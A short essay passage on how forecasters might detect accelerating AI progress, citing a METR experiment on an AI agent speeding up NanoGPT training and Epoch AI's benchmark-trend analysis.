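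Another possible sign is a new complement that makes an old, neglected method practical, as digital computers did for the fast Fourier transform. A forecaster could list abandoned methods, note why each one failed, and watch for anything that removes the obstacle. This would at least direct attention to the right places, but such a sign is much less reliable than a measured difference in scaling, because nobody seems to have counted the old methods that remained useless after the missing complement arrived.

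AI's contribution to research is easier to observe. METR tested how much an AI agent could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1% improvement by human contributors cost roughly $2,500. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agent's first improvements were cheap, but that its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. If later agents kept finding improvements at much higher spending, that would be a reason to expect faster progress in algorithms. The test was a single run on one narrow task, but it is probably better evidence than engineers' own estimates of their productivity.

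The most reliable sign is a change in the overall trend across many benchmarks, but Epoch AI could date the recent acceleration only roughly, and only after it had happened. The measurements may also get worse when people most need them. Kokotajlo fears that long tasks will become so expensive to create and to test on people that METR will have largely stopped measuring task length by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether AI's abilities were still growing steadily or had begun to grow much faster.
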